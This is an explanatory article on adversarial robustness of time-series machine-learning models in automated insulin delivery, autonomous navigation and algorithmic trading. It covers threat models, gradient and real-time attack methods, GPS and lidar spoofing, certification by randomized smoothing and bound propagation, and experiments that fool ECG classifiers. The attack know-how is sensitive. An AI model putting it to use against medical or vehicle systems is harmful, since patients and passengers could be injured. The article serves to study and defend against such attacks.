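# Adversarial robustness requirements for time-series AI in healthcare monitoring, autonomous navigation and algorithmic trading

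## Time-series models, their attackers and what robustness means

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters its data. Early research focused on images. In 2013 computer scientists showed that a neural network could mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice, and others later found the same weakness in models for speech, text and video. Models that work on time series have it too. A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the distance to the car ahead or the price of a share. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) applied the image methods to time series, and a specialist literature has followed.

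Machines increasingly act on these sequences without waiting for a person. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and financial markets already demand evidence that such machines work, but that evidence may not cover deliberate manipulation of the incoming signal. Determining whether it does requires knowing who might alter which signal, and by how much.

### Three systems that act on a stream of data

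An automated insulin delivery system treats type 1 diabetes with a glucose sensor under the skin, a controller that calculates doses, and an insulin pump. The fastest commercial sensors take a reading every minute (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*). One current controller is DBLG2, a phone app from the French company Diabeloop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared the app for people aged 12 and over. It uses sensor readings and the patient's entries about meals and exercise to predict glucose up to five hours ahead, and it sends the pump a new instruction every five minutes. The patient has to confirm meal doses, but the app makes background adjustments and small corrections automatically.

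DBLG2 uses predictive control, in which a mathematical model forecasts glucose and the software picks the dose that should keep it near target. Deep learning has not yet displaced this method. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes neural-network dosing as being in short feasibility trials. In one pilot covered in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, six adults used such a controller for a week. A false glucose reading can mislead either kind of controller, which makes the difference between them less important to an attacker.

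An attacker who has taken over a data link is best placed to falsify that reading. Bird and colleagues list wireless links, the smartphone that relays readings, cloud services and the controller's own radio as entry points. The review *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* points out that Bluetooth's authentication (proof of who is sending) and encryption are both optional. If the controller runs on a phone, a malicious app is another entry point.

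The second system is a vehicle that estimates its own position and predicts where each nearby car, cyclist or pedestrian will be over the next several seconds. It receives a satellite navigation fix perhaps one to ten times a second, motion readings from an inertial unit a hundred times a second or more, and camera, radar and lidar data at ten or more frames a second (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). It uses its estimates to steer, brake or accelerate, and revises the choice many times a second. The attacker is typically a person near the sensor who, without breaking into the vehicle's computers, might transmit counterfeit satellite signals, fire a laser at the lidar or place an object by the road that distorts the radar echo. Another driver could also move in a pattern designed to make the prediction model misjudge their path.

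The third is a model that trades on order-book data. An order book is the exchange's running list of unfilled offers to buy and sell a security, arranged by price. The model takes in the recent history of the book, usually the prices and quantities at the best few levels on each side, and estimates whether the price will rise or fall over the next moments. The decision is to buy, sell, cancel or wait. The fastest trading systems respond in millionths of a second, while models with heavier computation tend to work over milliseconds to minutes. A rival trader is entitled to alter this data, because every participant's orders become part of what everyone else reads. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists minimum price steps, trading hours and the supply of willing counterparties as market limits on what the rival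 can do. The rival also risks somebody accepting an order placed only for show.

### The vocabulary of attack

An example from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues illustrates most of the terms. A neural network identifies coffee beans from a spectrograph, a curve with one reading per wavelength of light. The readings are ordered by wavelength rather than time, but researchers treat the curve as a time series because the same methods apply. The network correctly labels one curve as Robusta, but after a small change to the curve, it labels it as Arabica. Arabica is more valuable, so a dishonest seller would have a motive to make the change.

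The altered curve is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Presenting it to the finished model is called evasion. If the seller had instead put false curves into the data the laboratory used to train its network, that would have been poisoning, a term that also covers tampering with the model or with components from a supplier. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning at the training stage and evasion after deployment.

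That distinction is less clear in systems that keep learning. DBLG2 has a module that tunes its settings using the patient's glucose and insulin history, so a run of false readings could in principle distort both today's dose and the settings used to calculate next month's doses. A trading firm that retrains its model on last week's market data is in a similar position, because that data includes whatever orders and trades its rivals chose to make.

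A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The coffee seller wants the label "Arabica", knows the network and can make small changes anywhere on the curve. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack. The attacker usually calculates whether raising or lowering each reading would increase the model's error, then moves every reading in the harmful direction. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. Researchers devised it as a quick alternative to earlier searches for a harmful change, which required more computation.

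In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals. They can submit many inputs and observe the outputs, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the original. Many cases fall between black-box and white-box, such as an attacker who knows a network's design but not its trained values. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical and defend white-box testing as a way to measure the worst case. White-box knowledge is sometimes realistic. OpenAPS, the insulin controller that Bird and colleagues installed in their test rig, is open source, so anyone can read its code. A rival trader can rarely query another firm's model directly and has to infer its behaviour from the orders in the order book.

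The perturbation budget is the limit that a test or proof sets on how far the attacker may change the signal. If *X* is the original series and *X′* the altered one, the rule is that the distance between them must not exceed a number ε (epsilon):

‖*X′* − *X*‖ ≤ ε

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues limited the change to each individual reading to ε = 0.1. Other distance measures limit the total change or allow for stretching in time, and there is a body of theory on how to choose among them. Real signals also have constraints that a single number does not capture. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* lists several, including that a sensor has a maximum reading, that physical quantities rarely jump, and that two sensors on the same body should record consistent motion. An attacker who ignores these constraints may be unable to produce the signal, or a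 simple plausibility check may detect it.

Robust accuracy is the share of cases a model still gets right when each input is attacked within the budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network labels 90 of 100 coffee curves correctly, and that an attacker working within the budget can flip 60 of those 90. The network's ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 30%. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the budget and the attack. A larger budget would lower it, and a weak attack would overstate it, so any measured value is an upper bound on the true one. For a controller that outputs a dose or a position instead of a label, robust accuracy also requires a threshold for how large an error counts as wrong. For insulin doses, that threshold depends on the patient, because an error of half a unit is trivial for some and serious for others.

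### Noise, attackers and intruders

People use "robust" for at least two properties of a model, and often fold in computer security as a third. The tests for them differ, and passing one gives little assurance about the others. (Legal texts add wording of their own.)

Robustness to noise and drift concerns unintended disturbances. The lecture slides *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* list the common ones for wearable sensors: poor calibration, a device that has rotated on the body, delays, mismatched sampling rates, and gaps when a sensor saves power or a link runs short of capacity. Drift is slower and occurs, for example, when a sensor ages or a market behaves differently after interest rates change. Such faults can be deadly even without an attacker. Bird and colleagues cite a manufacturer's recall of glucose sensors from one production line. The sensors gave falsely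 low readings, so high blood sugar went unnoticed for days. The reports included 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths.

Robustness to an attacker is harder to achieve than robustness to random noise of the same size. If a model adds up 100 readings and noise randomly pushes each one up or down by 0.1, the pushes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 1 (0.1 times the square root of 100). An attacker who pushes every reading the same way moves the total by 10. A model can therefore pass every noise test and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise. Some models also withstand small attacks but fail under larger, ordinary disturbances. A watch that slips round the wrist changes its readings by far more than a typical perturbation budget allows, so good robust accuracy within that budget doesn't show how the model will handle the slip.

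Ordinary cybersecurity protects the computers, networks and accounts around the model. The FDA warned in *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) that a stranger nearby could connect wirelessly to certain pumps and change their settings to deliver too much insulin or stop delivery. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way. Such an intruder can command the pump directly, without deceiving a model or falsifying a reading. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to established cybersecurity taxonomies, and also exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

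Cybersecurity failures and adversarial attacks can overlap. Breaking into a data link is a cybersecurity failure, and the false readings an attacker then sends over it may be adversarial examples. Authentication and encryption would block that route, but they would not stop a laser pointed at a lidar, which corrupts the measurement before there is any data to encrypt, or a rival's orders, which reach the exchange from a properly identified account.

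Fallback modes have a similar weakness, because a false reading that arrives on time and looks plausible will not trigger them. The software in Omnipod 5, another insulin system, stops its full automatic adjustment after 20 minutes without sensor data and gives no more than a preset background dose, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product. DBLG2 also returns to a preset pattern when it loses contact with the sensor or pump. Both are sensible responses to a jammed or broken link.

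Engineers and market regulators use the word "spoofing" for different acts. Signal spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false physical signal. For instance, the standard civilian GPS signal has a published format and carries no proof of origin, so a transmitter can imitate it and lead a receiver to compute the wrong position. Order spoofing means placing market orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. These orders are real, the exchange records them accurately, and anyone can trade against them until they are cancelled. A better receiver can in principle detect a counterfeit satellite signal, but checking the order-book feed for errors will not reveal order spoofing, because the deceit lies in the trader's intention.

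### What time adds

A doctor who doubts an automated reading of an X-ray can usually look again before treating the patient, but people cannot approve each decision made by an insulin controller, an autonomous vehicle or a trading system. An insulin controller on a five-minute cycle makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while the patient is asleep. A vehicle in traffic makes that many within a minute, and a trading system can make them in less than a second. People can still set limits in advance, watch for alarms and examine the logs afterwards.

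The alarms may also depend on the signal under attack. DBLG2 sounds an alarm when glucose falls below 55 milligrams per decilitre, a dangerously low level, but its only glucose readings come from the sensor. An attacker who makes the readings too high would cause extra insulin to be delivered and also keep the alarm from sounding.

Errors also outlast the input that caused them. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that rapid-acting insulin takes effect after about 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so a dose based on a false reading keeps acting after the readings are accurate again. A vehicle estimates its position from its previous estimate, so an early error can affect later estimates. All three systems run in a closed loop, meaning that the model's output changes what it measures next. The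 insulin changes the glucose level, the steering changes the view, and the trading model's orders enter the order book that it and its rivals then use. Feedback can correct a brief error, but it can also make a sustained one larger, which is why a test on isolated recordings may miss the harm.

Time series also lack an obvious visual check. A person can still recognize a stop sign in a doctored photograph, but nobody can tell by looking that a glucose reading of 180 should have been 120, since both are ordinary values. Small changes to a time series can be easier to spot than changes to an image, because a jagged edge stands out on a plotted line, but only if someone plots the line and knows what it should look like. An attacker can also avoid jagged edges by keeping the curve smooth.

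### Whether trading is safety-critical

*Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* groups algorithmic trading with healthcare monitoring and autonomous navigation as "safety-critical". In engineering, the term normally means that a failure could kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. The insulin pump and the vehicle meet this definition. Trading losses are financial, so trading is safety-critical only in a wider sense. A trading failure can be large, fast and hard to reverse, and it can cost people who never chose to take the risk, such as members of a pension fund caught in a disorderly market.

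This difference affects what a robustness requirement should include. A trading firm can cap its losses, hold capital against them and accept some manipulation when that costs less than preventing it, but a patient has no comparable way to absorb an insulin overdose.

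## What theory says about small changes to a signal

A perturbation budget turns an attack into an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the original signal, *y* the correct output and *f* the model. The loss *L* is the number that training tries to make small, a measure of how wrong the output is. The permitted set *S*(*x*) contains every altered signal that the attacker may present. The attacker looks for

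max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) over all *x′* in *S*(*x*)

An attacker changes the data while the model stays fixed, which is the reverse of training. A second common version of the attacker's problem is to find the smallest change that alters the output. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the original definition. Deep networks are too irregular for either version to be solved exactly, so attackers approximate. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of the fast gradient sign method's single step, and after each one it moves the signal back to the nearest point in the permitted set.

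### Why small changes add up

The simplest model multiplies each sample by a weight, adds the results into a score, and picks a label based on the score's sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this linear case to explain why the attacks work. An attacker who can change each sample by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to samples with positive weights and subtracting ε from samples with negative weights. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

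A 10-second electrocardiogram (ECG) recorded at 500 samples a second has 5,000 samples. If the model's weights are equal and their squares add up to 1, each weight is 1/√5000, or about 0.014. By changing each sample by ε, the attacker can move the score by 5,000 × (1/√5000) × ε, or about 70.7ε. Random changes of the same size typically move it by only about ε. The attacker's advantage over noise is therefore roughly 71-fold, compared with tenfold for 100 readings.

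A formula in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change that turns a linear score into its negative. If the score here is 1 millivolt (mV), a change of 0.014 mV per sample brings it to zero, and 0.028 mV per sample brings it to −1 mV. For comparison, the main spike of a heartbeat is usually around 1 mV tall.

Equal weights are the worst case. If a model put all its weight on one sample, its score would change by only ε, and real models fall somewhere between. Length alone does not make a model fragile. If the pattern that separates healthy from diseased traces is strong in every sample, the score grows with length as fast as the change an attacker can make to it. A model is fragile when it has learned to add up a faint pattern over thousands of samples, because a faint change can cancel that pattern.

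Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on images. Their one-step attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Adding random noise during training did not help much. A neural network trained with random changes of the same size as the attack's still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on attacked images.

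It is less certain that linearity also explains the weakness of deep networks. Many deep networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, and the linear account assumes that a signal and its attacked version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie on different pieces, with more creases in the attack's direction than in a random one. The attack may still work when the assumption is false, though. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient very probably flips the output of a network with random weights when the input is long enough. Trained networks are not random, but the proof makes it hard to blame the problem on one bad dataset or training run.

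### Which changes to permit

All of this depends on the permitted set. With equal positive weights, for instance, the best attack simply raises the whole trace by ε, and an ordinary ECG filter removes a constant offset before the model receives the signal. The usual limits go wrong in different ways:

| Limit on the change | What it wrongly allows | What it wrongly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Size per sample | A zigzag that no sensor would produce | A tiny shift in time, which alters steep parts of the trace a lot |
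| Total energy (the sum of squared changes) | One conspicuous spike that uses the whole budget | A faint offset over a long recording |
| Dynamic time warping | Shifts in timing that change the meaning | A faint offset over a long recording |
| Smoothness (how much the change may vary between neighbouring samples) | A slow drift that imitates disease or a market trend | Sudden realistic faults, such as a knocked electrode |
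| Frequency band | Changes in the band that carries the diagnosis | Clicks and jumps, which spread over many frequencies |
| Physical limits | Any false value that is plausible | Impossible readings, which an intruder on a data link can still send |
| Correlations between sensors | Coordinated changes to all of them | Tampering with one sensor in a system that never compares them |

Limits on the size of a change came from image research, where they roughly match what people notice. Wang and colleagues changed a single point by 37.72% in both a photograph and an ECG trace, and the change was hard to find in the photograph but obvious in the trace. They also argue that the smallest change is not always the hardest to notice, and propose comparing the altered signal's distance from typical members of its true class with its distance from typical members of the wrong class.

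A bigger flaw involves timing. Suppose the heartbeat spike climbs 1 mV in 40 milliseconds. No cardiologist would care if the trace were delayed by 4 milliseconds, or two samples, but that delay changes each sample on the slope by 0.1 mV, seven times the per-sample change that brought the linear score to zero.

Dynamic time warping (DTW) measures the distance between two series while allowing for differences in timing. It pairs every sample of one series with one or more samples of the other, keeps the pairs in time order, and matches the two beginnings and the two ends. It then squares the difference within each pair, adds the squares and takes the square root. The DTW distance is the smallest result among all such pairings. The series 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 are 1.41 apart by ordinary Euclidean distance, but their DTW distance is zero because DTW can pair the two peaks.

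DTW can always pair each sample with the one at the same time step, so the DTW distance never exceeds the Euclidean distance, and the same numerical limit allows more attacks. Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, take this as a reason to defend against DTW attacks in particular. But sometimes the timing itself matters. The gaps between heartbeats distinguish a steady rhythm from an irregular one, and a few milliseconds can decide which of two traders acts first. Users of DTW therefore limit how far a sample may move in time, and the right limit depends on the task.

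Belkhouja (2024), in *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning*, calls the choice of a similarity measure the key challenge in this field and develops attacks that constrain statistical features of the series as an alternative to DTW. Averages and spreads also miss some changes, since reversing a series leaves both the same.

Sensors that measure related quantities offer a stronger constraint. In a standard ECG, the voltage in lead II equals the sum of the voltages in leads I and III. Editing only one of the three recordings breaks this equation, but interfering with the signal at an electrode does not. A test should include such a constraint only if the attacker physically cannot break it or the deployed system checks it, because otherwise the test excludes attacks that would work.

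### Attackers who work in real time

Most attack methods assume the attacker has the complete recording and can change any part of it. A live attacker can't change past samples or see future ones. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this limit by letting the change at time *t* depend only on samples up to *t* − *d* − 1, where *d* is the delay for computing and transmitting. An attacker who waits learns more about the signal but has less of it left to change.

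Their experiment used one-second recordings of spoken commands. The attacker could add five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, because a loudspeaker cannot produce isolated single-sample clicks. A neural network learned when to emit the bursts by imitating an offline attacker that had the whole recording. It succeeded in up to 43.5% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the best offline attacker. The network's timing was off by 0.1135 seconds on average in the live attack, and by 0.1091 seconds even with the full recording. Most of the error therefore came from imperfect imitation, which better training could reduce, so the gap in success rates overstates the protection that comes from forcing an attacker to act in real time.

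An attacker working in real time may also have to ration attacks. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021) treats this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one by one and must accept or reject each on the spot. The attacker can attack at most *k* inputs in a stream, and theorists compare the result with that of an ideal attacker who sees the whole stream first.

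In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) limited their attack on forecasts of household electricity use to fewer than 10% of time steps, and report errors up to 2.42 times as large. They counted errors only at the attacked steps, so the figure does not describe the forecast as a whole. Their method also attacks when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide, which they treat as a sign of high confidence. A wide interval normally means low confidence, and errors at such moments tend to be large even without an attack.

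The direction of time also matters when theorists compare two sources of data, such as a market before and during manipulation. The standard Wasserstein distance is the average amount by which the paths from one source must move to match those from the other. For example, suppose a price starts at 100 in two markets and ends at 110 or 90 with equal chance. In the first market the middle price is always 100, while in the second it is 100.01 before every rise and 99.99 before every fall. The Wasserstein distance is tiny because the paths differ by only a cent, but a trader in the second market can tell from the middle price whether the price will rise or fall.

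*Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) therefore uses a distance whose matching rule can use only the information available at each moment. Under that rule, the two markets are far apart. *Time-Causal VAE* (2024), a method for generating artificial financial data, uses the same idea. The rule needs an exception for manipulators, who know in advance which orders they will place or cancel.

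### Errors that feed back

In a closed loop the attacker's changes can accumulate. Suppose that each step keeps a fraction *a* of the previous error *e* and adds the attacker's new change δ, which is at most ε:

*e*(*t*+1) = *a* · *e*(*t*) + δ(*t*)

If *a* is 0.9, the error cannot exceed ε/(1 − 0.9), or 10ε. Random changes of size ε would typically produce an error of about 2.3ε, so the attacker again gains by pushing consistently in one direction. If *a* is 1, earlier errors do not fade and the total error grows at every step. This is the case for a vehicle that estimates its position by adding up its speed, where a constant speed error of 0.1 metres per second puts the estimate 6 metres out after a minute. If *a* is above 1, the error grows exponentially.

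Engineers usually use feedback to correct for disturbances, such as a meal that raises a patient's glucose. Feedback works well for this, but it does not correct a false measurement. If a glucose sensor always reads 40 milligrams per decilitre too high and the controller holds the reading at 110, the patient's actual glucose is 70, which is close to low blood sugar. The better the controller tracks its target, the more of the sensor's error it passes on to the patient.

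A closed loop also makes the budget harder to apply. With a recording, the tester compares the altered signal with the original. In a closed loop, the first altered decision changes what the sensor measures afterwards, so there is no original to compare with. The tester has to apply the budget at each moment, to the difference between what a sensor that had not been tampered with would report and what the model receives.

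A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In an attack on its observations, the attacker shows the agent a false state *s′* close to the true state *s*, and the agent picks the action that suits *s′*. But the next state and the reward depend on that action and the true state *s*. The attacker aims to make the total reward as low as possible.

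A short-sighted attacker makes each action as bad as possible, while one that plans ahead steers the agent towards a state from which it cannot recover and may leave most actions unchanged until then. The share of actions that an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a vehicle may crash because of a single wrong steering command but survive a hundred slightly wrong ones. If the agent's behaviour is fixed, the attacker's task is itself a reinforcement learning problem, so the attacker can train an agent to solve it.

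### Certification by adding noise

An attack that fails proves little, because a better one might succeed. Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that none exists within the budget. Randomized smoothing does this for a model of any design. In the version of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, it has four steps:

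1. Make many copies of the signal and add fresh random noise to every sample, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the model on each copy and take the most frequent label as the answer.
3. Use the counts to calculate a cautious lower estimate *p*₁ of the winning label's probability and a cautious upper estimate *p*₂ for any other label.
4. If *p*₁ exceeds *p*₂, certify the answer for every change whose Euclidean size is below

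*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. The formula works because changing the signal shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Cohen and colleagues calculated how far the cloud can move towards that boundary before the winning label loses its majority. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two probabilities alone.

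For the 5,000-sample ECG, with noise of σ = 0.1 mV, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.05 × 4.652, or about 0.233 mV. This limits the total change, so a change spread evenly across the samples can be no more than 0.233/√5000 mV, or about 3.3 microvolts, per sample. Breathing and movement make an ordinary ECG drift slowly up and down. This drift, called baseline wander, can easily reach 0.1 mV. A smooth drift of 0.1 mV either way has a total Euclidean size of about 5 mV, over 21 times the certified radius, so the certificate does not cover it.

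More noise would enlarge the radius, but 0.1 mV is already comparable to the small wave that precedes each heartbeat, and stronger noise would hide that wave. A faster sampling rate does not help much. Cohen and colleagues point out that sharper images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information. By the same reasoning, four times as many ECG samples might allow twice the noise and twice the total radius. Spread over all those samples, the larger radius would still allow a change of 3.3 microvolts per sample.

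Certification also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for each large image on their 2019 hardware. Answering without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The method abstains when the vote is close, and an attacker can force it to abstain.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended smoothing to DTW, and they describe the result as the first certificate for that distance. The certificate applies to detectors that flag unusual behaviour in short windows, 50 samples long in most of their tests. They compute an ordinary Euclidean radius *r*. They then draw an envelope around the signal, from the lowest to the highest value within four samples on either side, and combine its widths into a single Euclidean size *W*. A changed signal that stays inside the envelope might be only a shift in time, so the DTW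 guarantee is zero unless *r* exceeds *W*.

That condition suits slow, flat signals. On the ECG above, the steep spike makes the envelope 0.2 mV wide at each sample on the slope. Two such samples alone give a *W* of 0.28 mV, which is larger than the radius of 0.233 mV, so that radius would give no DTW guarantee.

Liu and colleagues' formula also appears to overstate the size of a nonzero guarantee. Their argument depends on the smallest amount by which a signal at distance *r* can leave the envelope, which is *r* − *W*. For two samples, each with an envelope width of 1, and *r* = 2, their formula gives 0.73, but changing both samples by 1.41 produces a total change of 2 and leaves the envelope by only 0.59. The share of inputs with any guarantee does not depend on this formula, and it ranged from about 11% to nearly 100% across their models and datasets.

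### Certification by tracking bounds

Bound propagation, which uses no random noise, starts with the range of values each altered sample could take and calculates, layer by layer, the range each internal quantity of the network could reach. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and carries a memory, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, work through a network with two steps. The range of the first sample gives a range for the first hidden state. That range and the range of the second sample give a range for the second hidden state, which gives the range of the scores. Each unit of the network applies a curved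 or bent function, which the method encloses between two straight lines so that the ranges are easy to compute. The enclosure is slightly too wide, and the excess passes into the next step.

In Lin and Hong's illustration, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and a rival's is at most 0.21, so the proof fails even though the network may be robust. They then split one troublesome unit into two cases, positive input and negative input. The bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in the first case and 0.27 and 0.17 in the second, so the proof succeeds.

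Splitting helps less as the series gets longer. On recorded pen strokes, with the narrowest networks of one type, it made 20 of 50 failed proofs succeed at 30 steps, but only 5 of 50 at 45 steps. The longest series tested was 45 steps, or just 7 for LSTMs, a popular recurrent design with internal gates. At 500 samples a second, 45 steps cover less than a tenth of a second of an ECG. Among other approaches, exact methods work only for small networks, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025), which certifies recurrent networks by bounding how fast the output can change with the input.

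The excess can grow without limit even when the network is stable. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give an example in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, where the hidden state is two numbers and each step rotates and shrinks it. If every input stays within ε of zero, the true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. Bound propagation encloses the state in an upright box, but each step rotates that box, and the rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. After *t* steps the computed bound is 2.5ε(1.2^*t* − 1), which is about 93ε after 20 steps and over 22,000ε after 50.

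The same work has the most encouraging recent result for long signals. In some newer designs, including the state-space model Mamba, each step multiplies every number in the memory by a factor between 0 and 1, with no rotation. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes lose no precision from one step to the next in such models, although they can still lose some within a step. They derive certificates that hold for histories of any length, if the history repeats a known pattern or draws on a fixed set of inputs. They tested the certificates on text, and nobody has yet shown that they are useful for a heart monitor or a radar. How easily a model can be certified therefore depends partly on its design, which the developer chooses well before testing.

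### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees only that a model's answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that it measures the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, whatever the true label is. A model that calls every ECG normal would have a perfect certificate. Liu and colleagues found a similar case in their tests, where the highest share of certified inputs, 99.86%, belonged to a credit-card anomaly detector with an F1-score of 0.003, on a scale of detection quality from 0 to 1.

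An input that somebody has already altered can also receive a certificate. If a false heartbeat sits well inside the region that the model labels "normal", the certificate guarantees only that small further changes won't alter that wrong label. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where not to search, and they advise showing certificates only to trusted users.

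The guarantee also has limits. Cohen and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance that any one certificate was invalid. At that rate, an insulin controller making 288 certified decisions a day could produce up to one invalid certificate every three or four days on average. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to a network that calculates with exact numbers, but a deployed network rounds them.

The largest gap in the theory is how to choose the set of permitted changes. A valid proof for changes of up to 3.3 microvolts per sample may still be irrelevant if an attacker can cause larger ones. The limit has to be based on what the attacker can do and how much error the patient, passenger or firm can tolerate, neither of which can be derived from the mathematics.

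Most certificates also cover only the model's output for one window of data. In a closed loop, small errors within the certified range still affect the next measurement. A proof that a patient's glucose or a vehicle's path stays within safe limits would have to include the body or the vehicle as well as the network.

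## Experiments on recorded medical signals and general benchmarks

Researchers cannot tell from the mathematics how many trained networks are fragile, so they usually test networks on stored data. They train a network on part of a public collection of recordings and keep the rest for testing. A program then alters each test recording within a perturbation budget, feeds it to the network and counts the new errors.

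Such an experiment alters recorded data without touching a sensor, a data link or a patient. It can prove that a network's decision rule is fragile, but not that an attacker could get the altered numbers into a working device, or that a patient would come to harm if one did.

### The first benchmarks

Much of the early evidence comes from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series from the University of California, Riverside. In 2019 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a separate network on each of 85 datasets, covering subjects from food tests to engine noise, and attacked every network with changes of up to 0.1 per reading. Most series in the archive have a standard deviation of 1, so each reading could move by up to about a tenth of the signal's usual variation.

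The fast gradient sign method lowered accuracy by an average of 43.2 percentage points, and a version that takes many smaller steps lowered it by 56.89 points. On a dataset of French and Spanish hams, accuracy fell from 80% to 21%.

Short series resisted attacks better. The shortest, with 24 readings of Italian electricity demand, required an attack budget of about 0.3. This fits the theory that an attacker gains from having more samples to change. Length was not the only factor, though, because three of the six datasets hardest to attack were artificial. The researchers suggest that people built these around visible patterns, which tiny changes do not disturb.

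The altered series also fooled a second network with a different design, lowering its accuracy by 38.2 points with the one-step attack and 42.8 with the other. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target network. But both networks were trained on the same data, which an outsider might not have.

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, also attacked a classifier that has no gradient and gives each series the label of the nearest training series in DTW distance. They trained a "student" network to imitate the classifier's labels and a second network to produce changes to the series that fool the student. Some of those changes also fooled the original classifier.

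They report that all 42 datasets they tried were vulnerable to attack, but on some only a handful of attacks succeeded. Their black-box attacks on a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the signal, succeeded 761 times on a dataset of engine noise and 4 times on ECG200, a dataset of heartbeats. The changes were also fairly large. On ECG200 the mean squared change was 0.138, so a typical reading moved by about 0.37, well beyond the 0.1 limit in the larger study.

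### Heart traces and the doctors who read them

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that classifies single-lead ECGs, the kind a smartwatch records. They used 8,528 recordings from a public competition, each 9 seconds to about a minute long, and a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the competition. The network sorts recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke), other rhythms and noise, and was 88% accurate on the three rhythm classes.

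Projected gradient descent added square steps to the traces, which a real heart would not produce. Han and colleagues therefore blended each change with its neighbours and searched for the most harmful smooth change. They let each sample move by at most 10 units. The competition's files use 1,000 units per millivolt, so if the limit is in the same units, no sample moved by more than 0.01 mV, about a hundredth of the height of a heartbeat's main spike.

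The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test traces that the network had read correctly, leaving a robust accuracy of roughly 23%. The attack also worked without exact values. The researchers added random noise to one altered trace 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and the network misread every version. The attack still worked on 87.6% of the successfully attacked traces after they added noise. An attacker with imprecise equipment could therefore still succeed if the equipment's errors resembled this noise.

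Two doctors, one a heart-rhythm specialist, then looked at 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average they judged 246.5 pairs to belong to the same class, so the attack left the correct diagnosis unchanged in nearly every case. In another test they picked out the altered trace 62% of the time, compared with 95% for the unsmoothed attack and 50% expected from guessing. The specialist scored 65% over 100 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance, so the paper's description of the altered traces as "indistinguishable" is slightly too strong. However, a doctor in a clinic would not have the original for comparison.

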